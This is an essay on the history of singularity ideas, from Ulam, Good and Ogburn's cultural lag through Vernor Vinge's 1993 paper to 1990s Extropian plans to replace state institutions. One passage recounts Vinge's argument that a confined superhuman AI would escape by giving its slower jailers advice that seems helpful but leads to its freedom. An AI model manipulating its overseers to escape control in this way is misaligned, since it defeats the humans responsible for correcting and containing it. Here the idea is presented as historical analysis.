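# The technological singularity in 1990s transhumanism, and the dispute over whether social institutions can keep pace

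## Before 1990: accelerating technology, lagging institutions and the first Extropians

The technological singularity is the expected point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for existing models of the future. (Writers differ on whether the speed or the strangeness defines it.) In the 1990s the idea was taken up by the Extropians, a small group of transhumanists, who hold that humans may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The Extropians argued about the singularity for years, and many of them also had strong opinions about government and markets. The singularity raises an awkward question for people with such opinions. If technology keeps speeding up and social institutions (law, government, markets, firms, schools, custom) do not, does it still matter how society is arranged? Perhaps no reform can finish in time, and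 politics is wasted effort. Or perhaps institutions will determine who builds the new machines and on what terms, in which case politics matters more than ever. Both answers draw on older ideas about runaway progress and the slowness of institutions to adapt to it.

### Runaway progress

"Singularity" in this sense goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a long obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam of his friend von Neumann, who did founding work on game theory and early computers. In one sentence, Ulam mentions a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and he does not record when the two men talked or which of them said what. Just before this sentence, he quotes a different worry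 of von Neumann's, that people might one day lose interest in abstract science.

Still, both men were mathematicians and the term has a definite meaning. A singularity is a point where a function stops behaving properly, as 1/x does at zero. An essential singularity is a particularly bad one: however close you get to it, the function keeps taking values near every possible number, so it is not heading anywhere at all. Elsewhere in the memoir Ulam wrote that von Neumann, who knew an enormous amount of history, forecast political events by "a sort of analytic continuation", which is a mathematician's way of extending a function past the region where it is known. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, but together they suggest a fairly exact reading: at the singularity, the method von Neumann used for predicting politics would fail. (It had failed once already. He called most of the events leading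 to the Second World War correctly, then expected another calamity almost at once after it, which did not come.)

Ulam's sentence does not refer to thinking machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge set off the Extropian debate by arguing that superhuman intelligence would end the human era. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he remarked that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect the essential part.

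Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, according to the timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, developed that expectation into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention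 that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's argument is short and depends mostly on his definition. A machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual would also design machines better than people do, but this doesn't establish how large or fast the explosion would be. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and building a better machine takes factories, materials and experiments as well as thought. Good gave no reason to think these would never be the bottleneck. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was in favour of this, and his opening sentence makes human survival depend on building one early. Human arrangements enter the argument only through the proviso about docility.

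Ordinary computers, meanwhile, were improving at a rate that anybody could check. The standard example of exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling in equal lengths of time, is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the expected pace to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. At the slower pace, that number would double nine times in eighteen years, reaching just under 1.2 million. Intel's 486 chip of 1989 had 1.2 million. This close fit helps explain why people who worked with computers came to trust the trend.

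But an exponential curve has no singularity, because a quantity that doubles at a fixed interval is still finite on every date. To reach a singularity, the doublings would have to come faster and faster. Nothing in Moore's law implies that they will, but Good's argument gives a reason, which is that the designers improve along with the designs. People have often confused the two ideas.

### Institutional delay

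In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the delay before institutions adjust to new technology. He divided culture into a material part (tools, factories, machines and goods) and an "adaptive" part, the customs, laws and governments through which people adjust to the material part. He thought that in modern times the material part usually changes first, and that until the adaptive part catches up, people live under rules made for conditions that no longer exist.

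Ogburn's most careful example is the injured worker. When people farmed and made things by hand, accidents were few and the common law of negligence dealt with them well enough. If a bull gored a man, the court found out whose neglect was to blame and made that person pay. Railways and powered machinery then multiplied accidents, and from about 1840 judges in Britain and America allowed employers three defences. An employer could argue that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through the fault of a fellow worker. These defences covered most factory accidents. The remedy was workmen's compensation, which gives an injured worker a fixed payment more or less automatically, without a lawsuit. Ogburn judged that the United States came to need it sometime between 1850 and 1870 and that the law had caught up by about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years.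 He lacked better figures for the earlier decades, so he applied accident rates from the 1910s to them and estimated 300,000 deaths among men in industrial work between 1870 and 1910.

Most of that lag was a delay in starting. No American state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 had one by January 1922. Germany and Austria had passed theirs in the 1880s, which suggests that politics, and not just the machines, had a lot to do with the length of the delay. Ogburn's list of obstacles to change includes classes that profit from existing conditions, habit and the pressure to conform. The states' speed once they began gives some reason for optimism about institutions, although even that phase took a decade.

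Records show when a law changed, but measuring the lag also requires a judgment about when it should have changed, and Ogburn admitted that he had trouble placing that date. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's long history, attributes its appeal partly to this subjectivity, which critics attacked but which let social scientists take sides while appearing only to measure. Ogburn allowed that non-material culture can change first, and the encyclopedia article *Cultural Lag* gives his example of India in the early years of Buddhism, where religion drove the other changes. He also allowed that people could in principle prepare an adjustment before the technology came, but only with a very high degree of planning and prediction.

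The journalist Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that too much change in too short a time disorients people, much as a foreign country does, except that they have no home to go back to. He thought the weak point was the individual's capacity to adapt, so better laws would only partly help. He still saw a role for institutions, and wanted public bodies to screen new technologies before release.

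David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described a problem that even a fast-acting government would face. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and daily habits have formed around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the motor car, whose worst problem, according to a British royal commission at the start of the twentieth century, was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Faster lawmaking is a remedy for Ogburn's lag, but in this case it would only have produced laws against dust sooner. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can still reverse once they learn they were wrong. This is good advice for roads and power stations, but once a machine of the kind Good described is built, people may have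 no later chance to reverse the decision.

Von Neumann had already connected accelerating technology with lagging institutions in a 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, which has received much less attention than the sentence in his obituary. He argued that from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, the industrial revolution had an essentially geographical safety margin, because new techniques could spread over more land and into larger political units. By the middle of the twentieth century, that room had run out, and he saw the new technology as in "total conflict" with existing political units. Banning particular dangerous inventions would not resolve the crisis, he argued, because technologies and their underlying sciences are too intertwined to stop one without stopping all. He ended by asking whether people could make the necessary adjustments fast enough. His best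 answer was that the species had come through such tests before, with varying amounts of trouble.

How much trouble depends on how the two speeds compare. Ogburn's picture works when technology makes a jump and then holds roughly still while the law catches up. Suppose that it does not hold still. At a doubling every two years, the shortest lag in his accident case, 45 years, is enough to multiply a quantity by about six million, and a law that arrived then would fit a world long gone. (Transistor counts are not social consequences, so the figure shows only how badly a fixed delay copes with a doubling curve.)

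In *Re: Politics, Extropians*, a later message to the Extropians' email list, the novelist Charles Stross (2002) repeated an old observation that the real singularity was the industrial revolution, since nobody could have predicted anything after it from human history before 1790. If so, Ogburn's accident tables describe what a singularity is like for the people living through it. Institutions did catch up, but two generations late and after a great many deaths. It is much less clear that they would catch up in an intelligence explosion, because intelligent machines might take over the work of writing laws, which factories never did.

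### The first Extropians

The Extropians, who would later argue over whether institutions could keep pace with technology, began as two graduate students, Max O'Connor and Tom Bell. O'Connor, an Englishman, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. According to The Observer (1995), he was then the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that preserves the dead at low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Bell, who later became a law professor. O'Connor renamed himself Max More, Bell wrote as T. O. Morrow, and in 1988 they published the first issue of *Extropy*. The title was coined as the opposite of entropy and stands for a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity for growth.

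The magazine's early subtitle was "Vaccine for Future Shock", according to Deku-shrub, a later enthusiast who reassembled most of the issues online. The Extropians shared Toffler's diagnosis but, as the word "vaccine" suggests, proposed to treat people, using drugs, implants or clearer thinking to make them better at living with change. They had little interest in slowing the change down. They also thought about institutions. In *Extropy Institute information*, a notice about the movement's activities, More (1997) listed this question among the magazine's topics: "How can spontaneous order enable us to handle accelerating change?" Spontaneous order arises from many people's separate choices, as in a market, without a central plan. The question partly assumes that such order can help, and Extropian plans to replace institutions rather than reform them grew out of that assumption.

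In *Extropy Institute*, More (1998) dates the email list to 1991 and the Extropy Institute, an educational charity, to 1992. *The Subculture*, a later history, dates the Institute to 1990, but the date given by the Institute's own president is probably safer. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled that the two students had no money and said he did not recommend starting that way. The magazine had published 17 printed issues by 1996 and moved to the web in February 1998.

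The movement was tiny. *The Subculture* reports that it grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, and the Institute's third conference, held in San Jose in August 1997, drew 165. It still attracted press attention. A portrait in the Ottawa Citizen (1995) focused on the T-shirts, the special handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and adopted names such as Mark Plus.

Reboil's *Extropy* lists among the magazine's regular authors J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote on nanotechnology; Nick Szabo, who worked on contracts that software could enforce; Hans Moravec, a roboticist; and Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer. On the mailing list they met Robin Hanson, who became an economist, and two much younger participants, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to spend his career on the dangers of superhuman AI. They were technically trained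 and comfortable with extrapolation, and many were libertarians. Hardly any of the regular participants had run a government office or sat in a legislature, so they had little direct experience of government to draw on when they discussed how fast institutions can move.

Retrospective accounts tend to overstate the movement's membership. *a double feature on the extropians*, an introduction to two later essays on the movement, counts the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among its prominent members, but More's own notices mention them as keynote speakers at conferences, which is a looser connection. More also credits Finney and several other Extropians with creating Bitcoin. Finney was one of its first users, but nobody has established who its pseudonymous inventor was.

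### What survives of the list

Most of what we can now know about Extropian arguments, as opposed to published Extropian positions, comes from the email list, and the list's public record begins late. In August 1996, More (1996) told a subscriber in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that no archive existed for the first five years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. The record is ample from then on. The browsing tool *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which its maker announced on the web forum LessWrong, started with the original list's archive of about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. Given the size of the movement, many of those people must have taken part only briefly. Adding the successor list brought the tool to about 256,000 messages over 20 years.

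The gap before 1996 was partly deliberate. The early list was private and for paying members, and nobody could forward a message without its author's permission. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that one advantage was that people could speak with some confidence that their employers would not hear of it. Publishing old messages would require consent from a large number of people, so Freeman considered anything of value on the old list "essentially lost". In June 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of a great library. More, in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, saying that he had practically all of it since 1991 or 1992 and believed at least a couple of others did too. That corrects his 1996 statement, or at least narrows it to public archives. However, a private copy is of limited use to anyone else, and the early messages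 are not in the public collection.

Some evidence about the list survives elsewhere. For most of 1993 it carried more traffic than the list of the Cypherpunks, a neighbouring group devoted to cryptography and privacy, and its managers tried ratings and even quotas to cut down the noise. Traffic then fell. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (NetSurfer, 1994), a count forwarded to the Cypherpunks, lists 24 messages from 21 people for late May and early June 1994, with More contributing the most text. The list of the early 1990s therefore differed from the later one in more than size, because it went through a boom and a collapse, neither of which is preserved in the public record.

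The magazine partly fills this gap, but as an edited publication it shows the positions people were willing to put their names to, not who immediately objected, who gave way, or what most subscribers thought. The public archive does not include the list members' first discussions of Vinge's best-known paper on the singularity, which he presented in March 1993, when the list was at its busiest.

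## 1983 to 1993: Vinge's argument that superhuman intelligence would end the human era

The paper Vinge presented in March 1993 was the fullest statement of an idea he had been working on for a decade. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a later interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He thought that once machines matched human intelligence, new ideas would soon stop coming from people, who would then have no good way of knowing what came next. He turned this into a 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of the science magazine *Omni*. He called the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

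Ulam had taken his image from mathematics. In the column, Vinge used one from physics, comparing the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into. As a novelist, he also complained that an author who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back far enough for readers to understand the world of the story.

His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem by leaving out the singularity. According to a contemporary review in Publishers Weekly, it takes place 50 million years from now, when humanity numbers some 300 people. The survivors were in stasis, cut off from time, when everyone else disappeared in the twenty-third century, and they can only guess at what happened. *Murder in deep time* (2009), an essay on the novel, calls it the book that introduces the idea of the singularity. The column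 came three years earlier, but the novel seems to have made more of an impression. According to a reviewer for Prometheus (1987), a libertarian newsletter, Vinge made the prediction seriously in an afterword, and wondered whether the same change had already overtaken other species in the universe, which would explain why we hear nothing from them.

The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the book its 1987 prize for best novel, although the society's *40th anniversary celebration* of the book concedes that the novel's few survivors hardly form a society of any type. The detective, Wil Brierson, first appeared in "The Ungoverned", a story about a stateless region where private firms supply the police and defence. Vinge's fiction therefore has a working stateless society, followed by a singularity that removes its inhabitants along with everybody else. Many Extropians wanted such a society and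 expected a singularity, and the series gave them no reason to think that one would affect the other.

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in 1993 at Vision-21, a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The organisers wanted speculation about distant technology. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), also contain papers by Hans Moravec and J. Storrs Hall, who both wrote regularly for *Extropy*.

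### From faster hardware to the end of prediction

Vinge began with four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between computer and user becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
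- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But the routes aren't independent, and a stall in hardware progress would set back all four. By his own account, the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in notes he later added to an anthology reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he said that the fourth does too, indirectly.

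Vinge's dates also rest on hardware. He wrote in the abstract, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and predicted that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the body of the paper, he mentioned the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years already. To avoid a deadline that moves with the calendar, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This is a weaker commitment than the "will" of the abstract, and it allows seven more years than the abstract's deadline of 2023, thirty years after the talk. In 2003, with no sign of the event, he still thought the range reasonable.

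Vinge reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker, disagreed enormously about the computing power of a human brain. Some put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computation than people usually assume, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computer power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes 20 years and a factor of ten billion takes 66, so parity would come in 2012 or 2058, depending on how much computation a neuron does, which nobody knew. Vinge expected the software to arrive only after the hardware was well past parity.

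Vinge then drew an analogy with natural selection. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than evolution can test the results in the real world, one generation at a time. People can imagine what would happen if they tried an idea and reject the bad ones before acting on them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Vinge argued that a mind running such simulations at much higher speed would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals.

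Then comes the runaway, which is Good's intelligence explosion with one addition: each new kind of mind would arrive sooner than the last. The arithmetic is simple. If the first improvement takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ..., which never exceeds 20 years however many improvements there are. That would be a singularity in the mathematician's sense, which steady doubling never produces. All Vinge offered for the shrinking intervals was that there "seems no reason" why they shouldn't shrink. His analogy supports one big jump in speed, from testing in the world to testing in the head. It doesn't show that a second jump follows quickly, and people had their what-ifs for a hundred thousand years or more before any of them came near to designing a better mind. (On evolution's clock that is still fast.)

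The last step in the argument is that our models then fail. Vinge defined the singularity as the point where we must discard them "and a new reality rules". This too is an argument from analogy, that we could no more model the new reality than a chimpanzee could model a stock exchange. In a 1995 Wired interview, archived by Elon University, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". The 1993 paper is less strict. In it he guessed that there would still be niches for minds of human ability, some of them doing only signal processing, and that the greater minds would exchange thoughts at far higher rates than speech allows. He can't have believed that every model fails, or he would have had no basis for these guesses.

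### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which are equivalent to human minds but run faster, from strongly superhuman minds, which are better in some way that speed alone can't produce. To illustrate the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce a single human insight.

The distinction came up in his reply to Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, who had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely use its results. Vinge thought that even the weak kind would escape. He compared it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that would happen to lead to freedom. Two years for the prisoner would be about one minute for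 the jailers. If a legislature needed a year to pass a law, a million years would pass for the machine. Weak superhumanity would therefore be enough to defeat any institution that works by noticing a problem and then responding to it.

Participants at the symposium disagreed about whether speed is the same thing as intelligence. In the panel transcript NASA published, Moravec argued that anything like us but faster is smarter, because it can finish bigger problems in the time available. Geoffrey Landis, the moderator, objected that relativity would have been an impressive achievement even if it had taken Einstein fifty years. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, answered, "He came up with it faster than anybody else." An audience member pointed out that the first adding machine was already faster than a person.

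Vinge believed that the best guesses about life after the singularity, which are also stranger, came from thinking about the strong kind. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing or it will start to repeat itself, and once it has grown enough it may have little in common with the person it used to be. In the Wired interview, republished in *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), Vinge compared the self to a thimble of indigo dye tipped into a bathtub, which is then tipped into a swimming pool, where some blue stays visible for a while. Minds on fast networks might also copy parts of themselves and merge them with parts of others. He argued that good and evil as we know them are based on separate, unchanging minds joined by narrow channels such as speech.

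The point extends easily to law, though he didn't extend it himself. Voting counts persons, a contract binds one person to another, and a prison holds the person who committed the crime. If a mind can split in two before an election or merge with its creditor, these arrangements no longer have a definite meaning. This is a much stronger reason than the speed of change to think present institutions would not survive, but it applies only if strong superhumanity turns out as Vinge imagined it.

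### Jobs, ideas and undigested riches

Vinge also expected that, before the singularity, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until the truly productive jobs belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Economists had seen earlier predictions of mass technological unemployment fail, but he thought they would finally come true as a symptom of the approaching singularity. His evidence in 1993 was thin, consisting of programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design that had relieved engineers of drudgery.

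In the panel discussion Moravec took the same trend to its conclusion and, unusually, said what would happen to institutions. Companies would automate until no people were left in them, from the president to the sales force. Their taxes would support the rest of us, and "we are just retired". Later the companies would compete for territory in space, and dealings with people would become a tiny part of their business. This comfortable outcome depends on tax law continuing to bind organisations cleverer than the people who wrote it, and Moravec did not explain why they would keep paying. Vinge's paper repeats Drexler's bleaker remark about nanotechnology, that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

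A second symptom was that ideas would spread faster. When Vinge began writing in the 1960s, he could easily find ideas that would take decades to spread through the culture. By 1993 the delay seemed closer to eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination. If he was right, part of Ogburn's lag should shrink too. Before a state can adopt workmen's compensation, somebody has to hear of it and find it respectable, and that stage would now go quickly. Drafting and passing a law and setting up an office to run it would take as long as ever. Vinge did not discuss either effect. Stewart Brand, the guest editor who brought the paper to a wider audience, came closer to the subject in his introduction to *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version in *Whole Earth Review* magazine. He was persuaded that acceleration was already distorting "human institutions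 and expectations", whether or not a singularity lay ahead.

The paper's most interesting remark about institutions is Vinge's parenthetical prediction that, without superhuman minds, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was referring to Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) had predicted the end of progress. In Vinge's version of that future, hardware improvements level off in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the increasingly complex design of chips. People end up with very powerful machines, but none ever develops superhuman intelligence. The period would look like a golden age, but progress would end there.

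Cultural lag thus appears mainly in the future that Vinge did not expect. In that future, the golden age, machines have stopped improving and institutions have unlimited time to adapt, yet society still fails to absorb the technology it has. Vinge didn't explain why. One would expect the opposite, since Ogburn's lagging institutions should catch up when technology plateaus.

In his additions to the reprint, Vinge said he had left out the strongest objection to a singularity, that people may never learn to organise enough software to use the hardware. He proposed a half-serious law that the best performance of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that law, each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount to performance, so exponential growth in hardware power produces only linear growth in performance.

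### Whether a ban must fail

Vinge thought governments could not prevent this. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue. Each advance in automation brings such an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a law or custom against it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He used the same reasoning against building rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, and competition between people would favour the version without them.

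Vinge's only example of a ban came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people have forbidden machines that resemble the human mind. He misquoted the commandment in the NASA version and corrected it in a revised text, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The lack of real examples is strange in an argument about what governments can and cannot do, because by 1993 there was plenty of history to look at.

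The argument needs at least three premises. First, the technology must give a large advantage to whoever has it. Second, someone with the means to build it must be able to do so without others finding out in time or stopping them. Third, the advantage must go to the builder. Vinge defended the first premise but hardly addressed the second. The third conflicts with the rest of his paper, where he insisted that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

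Suppose a government that builds the machine first keeps control of it with probability p and gains G, and otherwise suffers a loss L along with everyone else. As long as its rivals hold back, building is worthwhile only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L. If p is one in ten, the gain has to be more than nine times as large as the loss, which may be human extinction. Governments in deadly fear should therefore want to hold back, provided each can trust the others to do the same. A government that expects its rivals to build regardless faces most of the danger either way and might as well try to be first. Frightened governments therefore face a problem of trust and inspection, which is still very hard but isn't the hopeless case that Vinge described.

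During the panel, Carol Stoker, a NASA planetary scientist, asked whether people really wanted machines that would put us out of business within fifty years. Krueger's answer was pessimistic. There is "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go", he said, "and if you don't get there first --". Nobody on the panel suggested how people could refuse such machines.

I think Vinge's best reply would be that no government ever faces the choice in this form, because the next advance in automation always looks useful and harmless. He expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it ("We were just tweaking some parameters"), and a treaty can't forbid a step that nobody can identify in advance. This version of the argument is much stronger, but it suggests that governments would fail to recognise the danger, whereas Vinge claimed that recognising it would make no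 difference.

The history of arms control gives Vinge some support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then built a secret programme employing tens of thousands of people, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. The Manhattan Project is an even closer fit, because it shows that believing in a rival can be enough to start a race. The United States built the first atomic bomb largely for fear that Germany would build one first, but the German effort was small and far behind.

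Other cases count against Vinge's argument. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers in the 1970s, but sixty years later there were nine. On 24 March 1993, six days before the symposium opened, South Africa announced that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them all. States do sometimes give up a military advantage, even one they already have. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments, and researchers largely complied until safety rules allowed the work to restart about two years later. A 1967 treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and as far as is publicly known, no state has done so since.

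These bans succeeded with the help of conditions that a ban on AI would have lacked in 1993. Making bomb material takes large, conspicuous plants and rare ingredients, whereas AI research took ordinary computers and a few clever people. Missiles on the ground can do most of what weapons in orbit would do, so countries gave up little by abstaining. The gene-splicing pause was short and was expected to end soon. Non-proliferation mainly restrains latecomers, while Vinge's argument concerns the first builder, whom it did not stop. On this record, a permanent worldwide ban on AI research looks unlikely to have held, but the word "merely" in Vinge's claim is wrong, because bans have kept the number of builders down and delayed progress, sometimes by decades. Vinge considered only whether a ban could stop progress, not how much it could slow it, and a delay of a few decades would matter a great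 deal to institutions trying to adapt.

### Small nudges and amplified people

Vinge thought people could still have some influence over the singularity. "We are the initiators," he wrote, and compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start and perhaps direct. People are free to set the initial conditions, but nobody knows which ones are right.

In the later additions, Vinge argued that the value of planning depends on how fast the change happens. Planning would be very difficult in a hard takeoff, where the passage to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours. A soft takeoff would take decades, perhaps more than a century, leaving time for thought and experiment. The worst case he could imagine was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states, with decades' worth of espionage compressed into the last few hours and human judgment surrendered in the process. Institutions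 do matter here, because rivalry between states produces the worst outcome.

In 1993 Vinge favoured what he called intelligence amplification, which meant making people more capable with computers and networks, alongside efforts to build a separate artificial mind. He thought amplification was probably easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. It was also already under way, mostly unnoticed. He reckoned that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, building decision software that takes guidance as well as giving it, and treating the internet as a joint human and machine tool. The internet was moving fastest of everything on his list, and he thought it might bring on the singularity first.

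Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building a mind from scratch, but he admitted that he couldn't. A reader of a draft told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. In a workshop after the talk, participants raised the possibility of a split in access between the general public and the universities, governments and companies that were coming to depend on networks. Vinge and another participant answered that public access was growing, and gave the Cleveland Freenet, a free local network, as an example.

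One of Vinge's proposals came close to the design of institutions. He wanted software that would make a group more effective than its individual members, and he described this as inventing a "Rules of Order" for a combined organism. The software would keep the group's attention on the problem and separate each person's expertise from their ego. He ruled out political uses in a parenthesis, writing that the automation there "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules!"

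The warning rests on a real difference between project teams and politics. Members of a team share a goal, so a tool that removes friction helps all of them. In politics people disagree about the goal, and friction such as debate, delay and the chance to object often protects the losing side. But people also write the rules of an ordinary parliament, and some rules are better than others at limiting the people who write them. Vinge didn't consider whether software could have that property. The *Whole Earth Review* version omits the parenthesis, so its readers got the proposal for better group decisions without the warning about who would control them.

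## 1988 to 1995: Extropian plans to replace institutions rather than reform them

Vinge kept his group software out of politics because he feared whoever would write its rules. Many Extropians hoped software would take over work from governments. They agreed that legislatures and courts were slow, but they regarded law, money and public debate as inventions that people could improve. They planned to build better institutions alongside the slow ones and let people switch. This promised to avoid most of the delay that Ogburn had measured. Workmen's compensation had to wait for a majority in each state legislature, whereas two people with computers could start using a new kind of money immediately.

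### From spontaneous order to open society

Max More summarised the movement's outlook in *The Extropian Principles* (1996), version 2.6 of a document he kept revising. Its fifth and last principle was spontaneous order. More wrote that people were evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a polycentric system, in which the market would coordinate many independent centres of power. He rejected rule by experts, arguing that prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather.

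This last argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and it helps explain why the Extropians were so calm about acceleration. If a new process makes copper scarce, the price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, without having to understand the change or vote on it. But prices only work this way if people agree on who owns the copper and somebody settles their disputes. These parts of the system are slow, so the Extropians needed to replace them too.

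The principle of spontaneous order proved hard to define. In 1991, "Cooperative Diversity" had stood in its place. In August 1996, Hal Finney pointed out on the list that everything that happens without a miracle is in some sense spontaneous, so governments might count as spontaneous orders. More answered that a spontaneous process might produce a government without the government being a spontaneous order. He then doubted that even the process qualified, because he couldn't name any rules in it that worked as property rights and prices do in a market. Eight days later, More announced that he would drop the principle. He wrote that most people did not understand it and that it might suggest Extropians liked every spontaneous order and its results. He planned to replace it with self-ownership, but in October 1998 *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) used "Open Society" instead.

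The new principle was milder. In version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (1998), More accepted that people could pursue extropian goals under many kinds of open social order, though not under theocracies or authoritarian governments. He endorsed the rule of law, recommended improving institutions one at a time, and said he was not attached to any particular economic structure. In 1996 he had credited the "market price system" with encouraging conservation, but in 1998 he credited "an effective economic system" instead. He also cut a reference to the singularity. In 1996 he had written that acceleration was leading there "in the eyes of some of us", but the corresponding passage in 1998 mentions only the acceleration. By then More was closer to reforming institutions than to replacing them, and the boldest plans date from earlier years.

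### Law from competing firms

Tom Bell, writing as T. O. Morrow, argued for replacing state law in his 1991 *Extropy* article "Privately Produced Law". The best-known account of how this might work is in *The Machinery of Freedom* by the economist David Friedman, which More put on his reading list. In Friedman's account, people would buy protection from private firms, much as they buy insurance. Suppose your television disappears and your firm traces it to a neighbour, who says it is his and calls in his own firm. The firms could fight, but fighting is expensive and customers would leave a firm that kept doing it. So the firms would agree in advance on a private court for disputes between their customers. Other pairs of firms might choose courts with different rules, and a court whose rulings people disliked would lose business.

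Under anarcho-capitalism, law could change as fast as firms could rewrite their contracts, so 48 states would not have to pass new statutes to deal with a new kind of accident.

The list argued in some detail about whether the firms would produce the right laws. In the *Extropians Digest* (1993) of 9 August, Robin Hanson took up Friedman's claim that copyrights and patents would probably not survive under private law. To illustrate Friedman's reasoning, suppose a writer has a thousand potential readers, and one of them considers a contract promising to respect her copyright. If he signs, she earns slightly more and writes slightly more, but almost all the benefit of the extra writing goes to the other 999. The writer and the reader would bear all the trouble of negotiating and enforcing the agreement, so they don't sign, and neither does anyone else.

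Hanson had found this convincing at first, but then noticed that people were already free to make such contracts. If Friedman was right, publishers should be selling each customer the right to copy all their future books, and mostly they weren't, although big companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard did sometimes license all their patents to each other. He suspected a flaw in the argument, perhaps that a publisher who sold cheaply to one customer would soon have to sell cheaply to everyone. He added that he was only an amateur at economics and not very confident.

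If Friedman's reasoning holds, the problem extends well beyond copyright. Bargains between two parties will tend to neglect any rule that mainly benefits outsiders, such as a rule against pollution or dangerous experiments. More's answer to pollution, he told the Ottawa Citizen, was to make the air private property. The outsiders would then own the air and could sue over damage to it. But someone would first have to assign the titles, and a factory's smoke would cross the air of many owners, each of whom would lose very little.

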